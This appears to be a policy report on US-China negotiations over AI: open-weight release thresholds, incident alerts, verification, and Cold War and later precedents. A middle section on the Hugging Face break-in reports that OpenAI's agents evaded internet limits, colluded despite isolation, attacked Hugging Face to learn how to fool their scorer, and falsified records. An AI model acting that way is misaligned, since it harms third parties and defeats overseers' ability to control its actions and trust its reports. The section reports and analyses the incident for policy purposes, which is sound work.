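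These controls seem intended to protect China's security and its position against the United States, with criminals at most a secondary concern. Even so, they could let the Chinese government stop a dangerous model before its weights leave the country, which its registration of online services does not do. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke read the proposal as a sign that China wanted to show it could cut off its open models, but was not doing so.

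The US government has moved less on this subject. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the government's unpublished framework for testing models before release says nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they are released. Companies submit closed models voluntarily, and Chinese developers have little reason to take part. Bessent also wants American companies to publish more open models, which would make it awkward for the United States to ask China to publish fewer.

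### What a danger threshold would need

On 3 December DeepSeek published the most detailed Chinese policy so far on when to release weights. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. For each of these dangers, DeepSeek will compare a new model with the best open and closed models and place it in one of three tiers, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

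| Tier | The model's ability in a given area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

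The policy has two good features that other developers could copy. It doesn't let a model pass on its average score if the model is ordinary overall but unusually good at hacking. DeepSeek will also test each model without the filters that run on DeepSeek's servers.

The main weakness of DeepSeek's policy is that its lowest tier depends on what competitors have already published. If Moonshot released a model that could help a novice attack a power station, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one under its standard checks. This is partly reasonable, because the second model would add little to the existing danger. But if every company followed the same rule, the least cautious one would set the standard for all. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (Liu, 2026), the committee's regular members also come from DeepSeek's own departments, and the policy relies on their judgement instead of fixed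 numerical limits.

A threshold that both governments could use would have to describe what a model enables someone to do, regardless of what other models can do. The Kimi K3 tests show how much the wording matters. If the threshold were the ability to take full control of a modern browser, K3 would have passed as safe to publish, because it failed on all 41 flaws. If it were the ability to complete an attack on a small, undefended network even occasionally, Moonshot would have had to withhold the weights. A low threshold would deprive defenders of useful models, while a high one might restrict models too late.

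They would also need to leave a margin for later improvement. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and *GLM-5.3* attributes all of its gains to further training. That training more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting flaws within about two months. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could try something similar with published weights, so a model released just under the threshold might later exceed it. To judge how dangerous a model could become, testers would have to retrain it themselves, as a capable criminal group might.

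Every leading developer would have to observe the threshold, because one published model above it would defeat the purpose. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the strongest models, but not those from developers in other countries. The governments would also have to decide what happens to a model above the threshold. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers of release instead of a choice between open and closed. A developer could, for instance, offer such a model only as a hosted service, with fewer restrictions for security teams it had checked. If these included teams at hospitals and companies outside the two countries, the rule would be easier to defend to people who share Delangue's concerns.

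## Whether the two governments could carry out and check a commitment

A threshold for dangerous models would matter only if someone in each country could test a model, judge whether it was too dangerous and, if so, stop the developer from publishing it. In both countries these jobs belong to different agencies, and the officials who run the talks do few of them. Each government would also need a way to check whether the other had done these jobs.

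### Who would have to act

| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Lead the talks | Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng in 2026, the Foreign Ministry in 2024 |
| Test frontier models | CAISI in the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency (hacking), the Energy Department (nuclear and radiological weapons) | Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Restrict a model | Commerce Department, through export controls | The internet regulator (CAC) for public services, the Ministry of Commerce for exports |
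| Pursue criminals | Justice Department | Ministry of Public Security |

Bessent has Trump's authority to lead the trade negotiations that the AI dialogue grew out of. But the Treasury has rarely worked on AI, and Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that will want to take part. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that helped draft the June executive order, has tried to take the lead on frontier models, though its main job is defending networks. The National Security Agency has more influence than its rivals, but it is an electronic spy service, which makes it an awkward choice for early talks with China.

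CAISI has the most expertise in testing but little political protection. In April the White House pushed out the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had previously worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing evaluations while the administration implemented the new order. It was publishing again by July, when it assessed Chinese models. Those assessments may make Chinese officials wary of working with CAISI, even though it has the American staff best able to discuss testing with them.

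Vice Premier He Lifeng oversees China's finance and trade. If he promised Bessent that Chinese developers would test their models before publishing the weights, he would need help from officials who don't report to him. The internet regulator answers to a Communist Party commission that includes Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. The industry ministry reports to another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing. The Foreign Ministry can speak for China abroad, but it lacks the rank to direct these bodies and the staff to evaluate a model.

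Asia Society calls the problem in both capitals an "expertise-authority gap", but it may overstate how much the gap matters when a leader is determined to act. The Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models ten days after an order that created no licensing system, and Xi can presumably settle a quarrel between ministries if he cares about the result. But another government can't easily rely on sudden interventions from the top, and a lasting commitment needs officials who do the same job every time a company finishes a new model.

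The Asia Society roadmap proposes mostly domestic remedies. China could concentrate testing in a few institutes and give them real authority. Its nearest counterpart to CAISI at present is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that does not test models itself, though several of its member institutes do. Trump could appoint a White House AI chief to coordinate the American agencies. Both governments would also need a regular way to consult the companies, whose staff know the models best.

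The roadmap suggests splitting the talks into layers. Technical bodies would compare evaluations, while diplomats and security officials would supervise them and decide what to do with the results. The talks would start with narrow subjects, such as cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. Asia Society thinks biological, radiological and nuclear dangers may be easier to discuss than hacking, because neither country wants others to acquire such weapons. The Energy Department tests AI models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting, but it has helped Anthropic design safeguards, and other American developers can now learn the method. That suggests officials can separate at least some of the useful knowledge from the secrets.

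Asia Society expects all this to take at least one or two years. The choice of delegates will be an early sign of how serious each side is. An American team with nobody from CAISI, or a Chinese team with nobody from the internet regulator or the testing institutes, would struggle to discuss anything beyond principles.

### What the incident channel leaves open

The incident channel, agreed in September, would require less of these agencies than a limit on releases. Even so, by mid-November neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, what would justify an alert or what should happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

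The most detailed public design is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, two researchers at IAPS. They define an incident as a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is tampered with or misused. The event must also endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. Their examples include non-state actors stealing a model's weights and a hijacked AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and attacks that one government blames on the other.

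Excluding hostile acts by governments makes sense, since no government would use a shared safety channel to report its own attack. But officials often can't tell an attack from an accident in the first hours of an emergency, as Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes. LaRoche wrote that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

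An alert might not remove the suspicion, because the government that received it could take it for a cover story. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes a worst case in which an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory could enter networks that serve both civilian users and nuclear command, and the country under attack might think a war had begun. Several things would have to go wrong in a row for that to happen, but the possibility explains why a fast and believable message could be worth having.

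The channel Bessent described has a large gap because it covers only incidents involving each country's own models. A gang that attacked a bank with an altered copy of an open-weight model might leave no sign of who had built the model, so neither government would clearly have to report it. The channel he described also wouldn't cover a model from a third country. In an example Lawfare published in 2024, China learns that another country's AI system is gathering money on stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure. For the channel to help against non-state actors, either government should be able to use it regardless of who made the model.

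The two sides would also have to decide whether to include military AI. Anonymous military sources told CNN that in the spring of 2026 the United States nearly moved to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because of an AI system's false output, according to TechSpot's summary, *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*. Karson and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies, because governments are quick to cut military contacts during a dispute. IAPS has separately proposed a wider dialogue with both civilian and military groups, which would adapt existing defence channels for accidents involving military AI. The wider dialogue would cover more of the danger but would probably take longer to negotiate.

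Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department send and receive messages for the United States, with technical help from CAISI. The department already runs the American end of a similar channel for nuclear notices. In China, the Foreign Ministry could work with the internet regulator, or the regulator could take the lead. This arrangement would bring in technical staff early and move the channel away from Bessent and He Lifeng, who might otherwise have to discuss an emergency in the middle of a tariff negotiation.

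However, the State Department and the Foreign Ministry usually won't be the first to see an incident. Al-Sayed points out that governments can report on their own missiles because they control them, whereas private companies hold the information about frontier models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also saw the absence of companies as a weakness of the plan.

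Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that Congress has not defined an AI incident or decided who should investigate one. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but Karson and Koh consider domestic reporting weak in both countries. They would still start negotiating the channel now, because negotiations will take time and domestic rules could be improved later.

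Karson and Koh would impose no duty to act after an alert. A short first message could still cover what the system has done, whether it is under control, which networks are in danger and whom to call. A fuller account could follow after the emergency, and officials could review it at their next regular meeting.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months before the two governments agreed to open a channel. The case is useful because both companies have published dates, and outsiders examined part of what happened. Two staff members of METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August.

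METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI's automated scorer would mark their test, so that they could fool it. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. METR stated that, apart from cases marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

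OpenAI gave the fullest timeline in its own technical report, which METR did not check.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run get round limits on internet access | An OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity in the research network | OpenAI staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service and shuts it down | OpenAI, and the service's maker a day later |
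| 8 July | Agents in new tests reach the internet | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI, which does not yet see the connection |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
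| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | Everyone |

The US government could not have sent China an accurate alert before 20 July, a week after the break-in ended and a day before OpenAI told the public. OpenAI had earlier internal warnings and accepts that some could have led to a faster response, but US officials could not have passed them on without first hearing about them. A White House official said that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

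Whether the attack would have met a threshold depends on the wording. It damaged a company's systems, so it fits the property part of Karson and Koh's definition. It hardly needed a large-scale response, since Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion without outside help. Under Bessent's test of a threat to national security, officials could have argued either way. The attack did little harm, but it was evidence of what a group of agents could do to a more important target.

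The result is similar under state law. California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, three of the four categories require actual harm, in one case more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They concluded in July that the break-in arguably did not qualify, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

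METR found in August that the agents had researched ways to falsify their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some small falsification. This strengthens the argument that the agents used deception, but they were trying to fool a scorer, and the law also requires proof of a greater catastrophic risk. Officials would have had to wait five weeks for this evidence before deciding whether the law required a report. A threshold for an international alert should therefore depend on facts a company can establish in a day, such as whether a model has entered someone else's network without permission.

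The most dangerous period for US-China relations would have been 16 to 20 July, when people knew that an AI system had attacked Hugging Face but not whose it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards disabled or an open-weight one. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement, and an investigator could have suspected China. According to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, Stella Biderman, head of the research group EleutherAI, said people would have considered the attack "an act of cyberwarfare" if the model had been Chinese.

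If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, and Chinese officials had used the channel on 16 July to ask whether an American model was responsible, the State Department would have had to ask every leading American developer to search its records. OpenAI still did not suspect its own agents on 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, so the truthful American answer would have been "we don't know", which would have sounded evasive. The channel should therefore let a government ask questions as well as send alerts, and each government needs a contact at every major developer who can search that developer's records within hours.

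If a criminal gang used an account with an American AI company to attack the US power grid, China could deny involvement through the channel between the two governments. But it could not prove its denial, because the records that could clear China would belong to the company.

An AI accident could realistically reach a foreign government. EconoTimes reported that, according to OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack, but China might have reacted differently to a similar intrusion.

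### What each government would have gained or feared

The United States would have lost little by telling China about the Hugging Face case on 20 July, because the news was about to come out anyway. Some Chinese developers distribute their models through Hugging Face and would have wanted to know whether anyone had altered the files, though Hugging Face had found no sign of that. The United States could also have asked for similar warnings in return.

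American officials might still have hesitated to send an alert. The agents had used software flaws that the maker had not yet fixed, and a detailed alert could have helped Chinese hackers use them too. Most of the agents also ran on an unreleased model, and OpenAI would not have wanted its abilities described to a rival government. An alert could avoid both problems by describing an incident's effects and leaving out the method.

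A Chinese official in the same position might also fear that, if they reported that a Chinese company had lost control of a model, Washington would assume the Chinese government had ordered the attack. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Lim and Kok reported that China called the accusation groundless. Staying silent would be worse than reporting if American investigators later traced the attack to China, but the official might hope that they never would.

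Both governments will therefore be most willing to report incidents that are about to become public or that the other side has already noticed. They have much less reason to report a near miss inside a company, even though incidents like those of June and early July would give the most useful warning. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argued that treating every AI link with China as a loss can harm American security, since Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model to investigate the attack. Officials who accept that argument may share more, but reporting a failure that nobody else knows about would still be embarrassing.

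### Which promises the other side could check

The September agreement has no means of verification or enforcement. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) therefore treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces the risk of misunderstanding, rather than as arms control. Such a step is enough for an exchange of views, but if the two governments later promised specific action against criminals' use of AI, each would want to know whether the other was keeping its word.

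| Promise | What the other government could see | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the weights of dangerous models | Any public release, almost at once | Private transfers and use inside the company |
| Adopt domestic rules on testing | Published rules | Unpublished rules, weak tests and exemptions |
| Prosecute people who misuse models | Announced charges and open trials | Cases that the police never pursued |
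| Make companies protect their weights | Very little before a stolen copy turns up | Most weaknesses and many thefts |

A promise to withhold dangerous weights is the easiest to check. If a Chinese company published a model above the agreed threshold, American testers could download and test it, as CAISI already does. But they would discover the breach only after criminals could download the model too. The risk of being caught may still deter a government that wants to keep its reputation.

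This kind of checking would also be one-sided. The strongest American models are mostly offered as hosted services that restrict access from China. Chinese officials could see that a company had not published a model's weights, but would find it harder to test the service's safeguards. They might reasonably refuse a deal that let American experts examine every important Chinese model while American companies kept theirs closed.

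Each government would find it hard to tell whether the other enforces its domestic rules. Chinese officials would have to take the classified US hacking test largely on trust. American officials can read China's regulations, but they can't easily tell whether the internet regulator examined a model's hacking skills or only its political answers.

It is easier to check whether a government prosecutes a particular suspect than whether it keeps a general promise to prosecute. If American police gave Chinese police a suspect's name and evidence that the suspect had used AI to attack a hospital, the Americans would at least learn whether an arrest followed. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the evidence might be weak or the suspect might have official protection. The two countries' drug police already work together on individual cases, so officials could start by handling AI-enabled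 fraud the same way.

Company security is the hardest of the four to check, although it matters a lot for keeping models from non-state actors. A company might not know that a careful thief had stolen its model. Letting foreign inspectors look for weak points would create a new risk of spying. For now, each government could publish a minimum standard and ask for an independent audit, but the other government would have little reason to trust an auditor it had not helped choose.

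Some promises about human control would be even harder to check. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes a proposal to require human control over cyberattacks with serious consequences. The victim of a cyberattack usually can't tell whether a person approved it. The promise about military decisions that Bessent described in November has the same problem.

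### Checking without giving away secrets

Chinese researchers have argued that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, according to Asia Society. American officials tend to hear this as a request for technology. Cai's conditions for the talks also rule out audits of Chinese weights, so both sides would need methods of checking that reveal less. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on such methods relatively safe for rivals to share. The two governments could begin with tools that already exist.

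One of these is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. It could support a promise to test open-weight models in four steps:

1. The two governments agree on a set of tests.
2. A Chinese institute tests a model and records the hash of its weights with the results.
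3. The institute gives the hash and the results to the American side before the company publishes the model.
4. After publication, American testers download the model, confirm that the hash matches and repeat some of the tests.

If the American testers got very different scores, they would have reason to think the first tests were careless or the report dishonest. The hash would rule out the explanation that the institute had tested another version. Neither side would need to enter the other's laboratories. But the method works only for models whose weights are published, so the United States could offer the same only for American open-weight models, and models that companies keep to themselves would go unchecked.

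For hosted models and serious accidents, METR's work at OpenAI is a more useful example. Outside investigators saw unredacted records on the company's premises, then published their conclusions and stated whether removing confidential material had affected anything important. The two governments could ask investigators acceptable to both for a similar statement. China would probably object to a team of only Americans, and the United States would object to Chinese investigators inside OpenAI. Experts from a third country might be acceptable, though an American company would still have to let them in.

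Arnold and Llerena suggest a lighter method for domestic reporting, which the two governments could borrow. Laws could let companies combine their reports and remove names, so that officials learn how often a problem occurs but not which company found it. If each government shared a yearly count of attempts to steal model weights, for example, the other could learn something about the danger without learning how any company defends itself. Neither government could verify the other's count, but a report of no attempts would be hard to believe.

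European regulators could provide a partial check on incident reports. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and this requirement should apply to Chinese and American companies that offer such models in Europe. The Act also allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under a suitable agreement. Neither Washington nor Beijing would want European officials to judge its honesty, but each would have less reason to hide an incident from the other if it expected regulators in Brussels to learn of it.

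## What earlier dealings between rivals suggest

The United States has worked with rivals against shared dangers, with the Soviet Union during the Cold War and with China since the 1990s. Those cases can't settle the arguments about AI, but they offer some evidence of what makes such arrangements last. Useful points of comparison are whether both governments feared the same thing, whether one was pressuring the other, whether each could tell if the other complied, and how long the arrangement lasted.

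### The hotline between Washington and Moscow

In 1962 American and Soviet diplomats both proposed better communications between their leaders, each as part of a plan for complete disarmament, but neither plan succeeded. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed a direct link as a separate measure. The two governments signed an agreement on it six months later, according to the US government's history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963).

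The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter line that ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio backup through Tangier. Each government wrote in its own language and prepared the coding tapes for the messages it sent. Both feared an accidental war, and neither had to punish the other to get the line. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, so each side could easily tell whether the line worked.

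During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the Washington-Moscow hotline to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. The two governments used the hotline again in 1973 and modernised it three times by 1988. The US government concludes in its history of the hotline that it "proved its worth", but the US helped create it, and nobody can know what would have happened without it.

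Like the US-China incident channel, the hotline had no published threshold for an alert. American diplomats argued in 1962 that listing in advance every situation in which leaders might use the hotline was neither necessary nor desirable. The AI channel probably needs clearer rules than the hotline did, because an AI incident may look like an ordinary software fault for days, whereas a president knows when two fleets are close to each other.

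The 1963 US-Soviet hotline agreement requires each government to keep its end of the line working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it does not require the leader to answer.

Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward in arms control" and hoped that broader measures would follow. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. People who hope that narrow AI talks will lead to wider ones can cite this sequence, though fear after the missile crisis may have led to both agreements.

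### Rules for warships

American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other in the 1960s. Warships bumped hulls, and in May 1968 a Soviet bomber flying close to an American aircraft carrier crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew. The United States proposed talks that year, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. It bans mock attacks and requires ships shadowing the other side's vessels to keep a safe distance. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and officers meet every year to review them, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

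Incidents between American and Soviet forces at sea fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). During the 1973 war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Relations were already improving in the early 1970s, which could explain part of the fall. But in 1985, after several years of bad relations, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were still "way down".

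The agreement also survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The following April the US Navy accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules several times around the USS Harlan County, and its commander considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review existed to deal with such violations, and that the Soviet side could treat a delay as a breach. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), the Americans went to Moscow in May as planned but refused the lavish entertainment outside the capital, although their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

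Both sides changed their behaviour because of these meetings. Lehman said in 1983 that the Soviets had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

According to McKinney's review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* (2019), the US-Soviet agreement on naval incidents lasted because naval officers rather than diplomats handled complaints, and because those officers had to meet every year. Soviet commanders also seem to have feared that their own inexperienced officers might start a fight with the Americans. But McKinney notes that Winkler used almost no Russian sources, so the account of Soviet motives is uncertain.

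The negotiators succeeded partly by leaving out a dispute they could not settle. The Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, and the US Navy did not. The two sides agreed on general rules of conduct and promised to return to the question, which was still open 45 years later, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. This supports the advice to leave chips out of the AI talks, although the distances mattered far less to Moscow than chips do to Beijing.

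The agreement helped less where the two countries disagreed about the law. It covered only the high seas, and in 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that had entered waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage. The following year the Soviet Union acknowledged the right, and the United States quietly stopped sending warships there to assert it. Russian aircraft have flown dangerously close to American ships since then, but the U.S. Navy resumed the annual consultations after missing 2020 because of the pandemic.

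A US-China version would face other problems. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who worked on maritime talks with China, advised against one in 2012. The two countries interpret the law of the sea differently, and an agreement between navies would not bind the civilian vessels that did most of the harassing. In 2009, for example, two Chinese cargo ships directed by government vessels blocked an American surveillance ship. An AI agreement would have a similar gap if its rules bound officials but not companies.

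### Keeping nuclear weapons from other countries

Bessent's aim of keeping capable models from non-state actors most closely resembles the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy said publicly that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. American and Soviet leaders both feared that a new nuclear power could draw them into a war, and each wanted to keep its allies under control.

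The United States and the Soviet Union led the negotiations for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks after the first signatures, but President Richard Nixon still supported ratification.

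In 1974 India exposed the weakness of the arrangement by exploding a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975 seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which still exists and which China joined in 2004.

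Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only one reason, since many countries never wanted such weapons or relied on an ally's. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Even so, the treaty is the best example of two rivals imposing limits on other countries and having compliance checked for more than half a century.

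The United States and the Soviet Union put little pressure on each other to join this effort, but a good deal on other countries, including their own allies. Such pressure works less well on criminals, who don't sign treaties and can't be reached through diplomatic channels. It could work on a third government whose companies publish dangerous models.

The treaty also created a privileged group, which China resented at first. Mao Zedong had already dismissed an American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology as hypocritical propaganda, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). China did not join until March 1992, more than 20 years after the treaty took effect. Chinese writers who now complain of an "exclusive AI club" are making much the same objection. China dropped its own objection once it was accepted into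 the nuclear group and had gained an interest in keeping others out.

In the early 1960s the United States also gave the Soviet Union the basic idea for the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that the idea was simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. A lock on a Soviet weapon protected Americans too, because it kept a terrorist or a disobedient officer from using the weapon.

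Chinese specialists later asked for the same technology when Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited their test site. Agnew supported the request but could not persuade the US government. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had received help with such locks from Russia. If they were right, the United States gained little by refusing and lost a chance to learn how China protected its weapons.

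RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the case of the locks to suggest that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer, but it cautions that AI safety methods could also help China build better models. RAND therefore thinks officials may do better to discuss how to manage risks and report incidents than to share technical methods. It also notes that experts who have already worked together can make later cooperation possible. The contact between Los Alamos and China's weapons scientists supports this, since it came about partly through an American and a Chinese physicist who had worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964.

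### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The best example for supporters of pressure is the agreement that President Barack Obama and Xi announced on 25 September 2015. Each promised that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying, which both governments continued.

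American companies were the main victims of the hacking and Chinese companies stood to gain from what the hackers took, so the two countries did not share a threat. The United States had therefore put pressure on China. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against foreign hackers. By September newspapers were reporting that his administration had prepared sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. After Xi agreed to the promise, the administration did not impose them, so China got something in return.

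*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, is the main study of what happened next. It examined activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating in China or supporting the Chinese government. According to Lawfare, its chart showed 60 to 70 active break-ins a month in 2014 and fewer than 10 a month from the autumn of 2015. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a fall of about 90% over two years.

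The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. The timing better fits the charges of May 2014. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that some people in the Obama administration saw the decline as proof that their approach had worked.

FireEye was less sure and gave several causes. Xi was bringing the military's hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain. In 2013, security companies, including FireEye, had also begun exposing Chinese operations. These changes came at about the same time as the American charges, so the data can't show how much effect each had. FireEye could also see only part of the activity, mostly attacks on its own customers, and more careful hackers would have been harder to count.

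Hacking did not stop, either. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into the networks of companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. It is unclear whether these break-ins breached the promise, because an outsider can rarely tell whether a hacker who enters an aerospace company's network is working for a spy agency or a competitor.

In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies around the world in association with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials said publicly that China had broken its commitment, which by their account had lasted about three years. China denied this. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China may have felt it had less to lose.

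The 2015 case supports a particular kind of pressure, in which the United States makes a believable threat and then drops it in return for something specific. It is a weaker guide to dealing with criminals, because the United States wanted the Chinese government to give up something that government found useful, whereas any government gains by stopping a ransomware gang from attacking its own country's banks.

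### Nuclear security and the Beijing training centre

American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began working together in the mid-1990s on how to guard and account for nuclear material. Hecker, who then directed Los Alamos, wanted a broader scientific programme, but the State Department limited the work to safeguards and preventing the spread of weapons because many officials feared spying. Joint projects began in 1997, and in 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear material.

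In 1999 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen designs for American warheads. China cut off contact with the American laboratories, and US agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged their staff from renewing it. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that spying had given China secret information about warheads. The panel also warned against giving up scientific contacts that could make both arsenals safer, but Hecker says Congress ignored that advice.

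When the George W. Bush administration tried to revive the programme, a Chinese general said the Americans would first have to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and that both countries had benefited. US officials could agree that it had been legal, but would not sign a statement that both countries had benefited. Cooperation between the weapons laboratories never resumed, though China's weapons scientists went on working with their Russian counterparts.

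American laboratories and Chinese civilian institutes achieved more. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they improved the protection of 11 facilities that held radioactive material and removed thousands of radioactive sources from other sites. Obama's nuclear security summits led to a 2011 agreement to build a training centre outside Beijing. The centre opened in March 2016 and trains people from China and the wider region.

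The United States and China did not share a fear of nuclear terrorism at the start. In 2004, Hecker's Chinese colleagues told him it was not a problem in China, and he needed several visits and workshops to change their minds. If the same is true of AI, officials can start talks before the two governments agree on which dangers are most serious, because talks can change their views.

Each side could see the new equipment at civilian sites, but not what happened at military ones. Hecker believes security improved at all Chinese nuclear sites, though he admits he can't be sure how much the military adopted. Friendly contact did not make China open about its weapons either. In October 1994, the head of China's weapons laboratory received Hecker's delegation the same week the laboratory tested a nuclear device, and Hecker learned of the test only later. Hecker is a committed supporter of this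 cooperation, so his judgement of its benefits deserves some caution, but he reports the failures in detail.

Rivalry between the two governments has since derailed the official cooperation on nuclear security that produced the centre, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a Washington non-profit. But in July 2026 NTI brought American and Chinese experts together at the centre for an unofficial meeting, where they also discussed how AI could help protect nuclear sites.

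### Fentanyl and private sellers

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. Chinese companies supply many of the chemicals that Mexican gangs turn into the drug, usually without being part of the gangs. Fentanyl is the closest earlier case to keeping models from criminals, because the United States wants the Chinese government to control what private companies sell.

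In December 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would control all fentanyl-like drugs as a single class. The rule took effect in May 2019, and direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply. Chinese sellers then shifted to shipping precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug, to Mexico. When governments restricted one precursor, traffickers switched to another.

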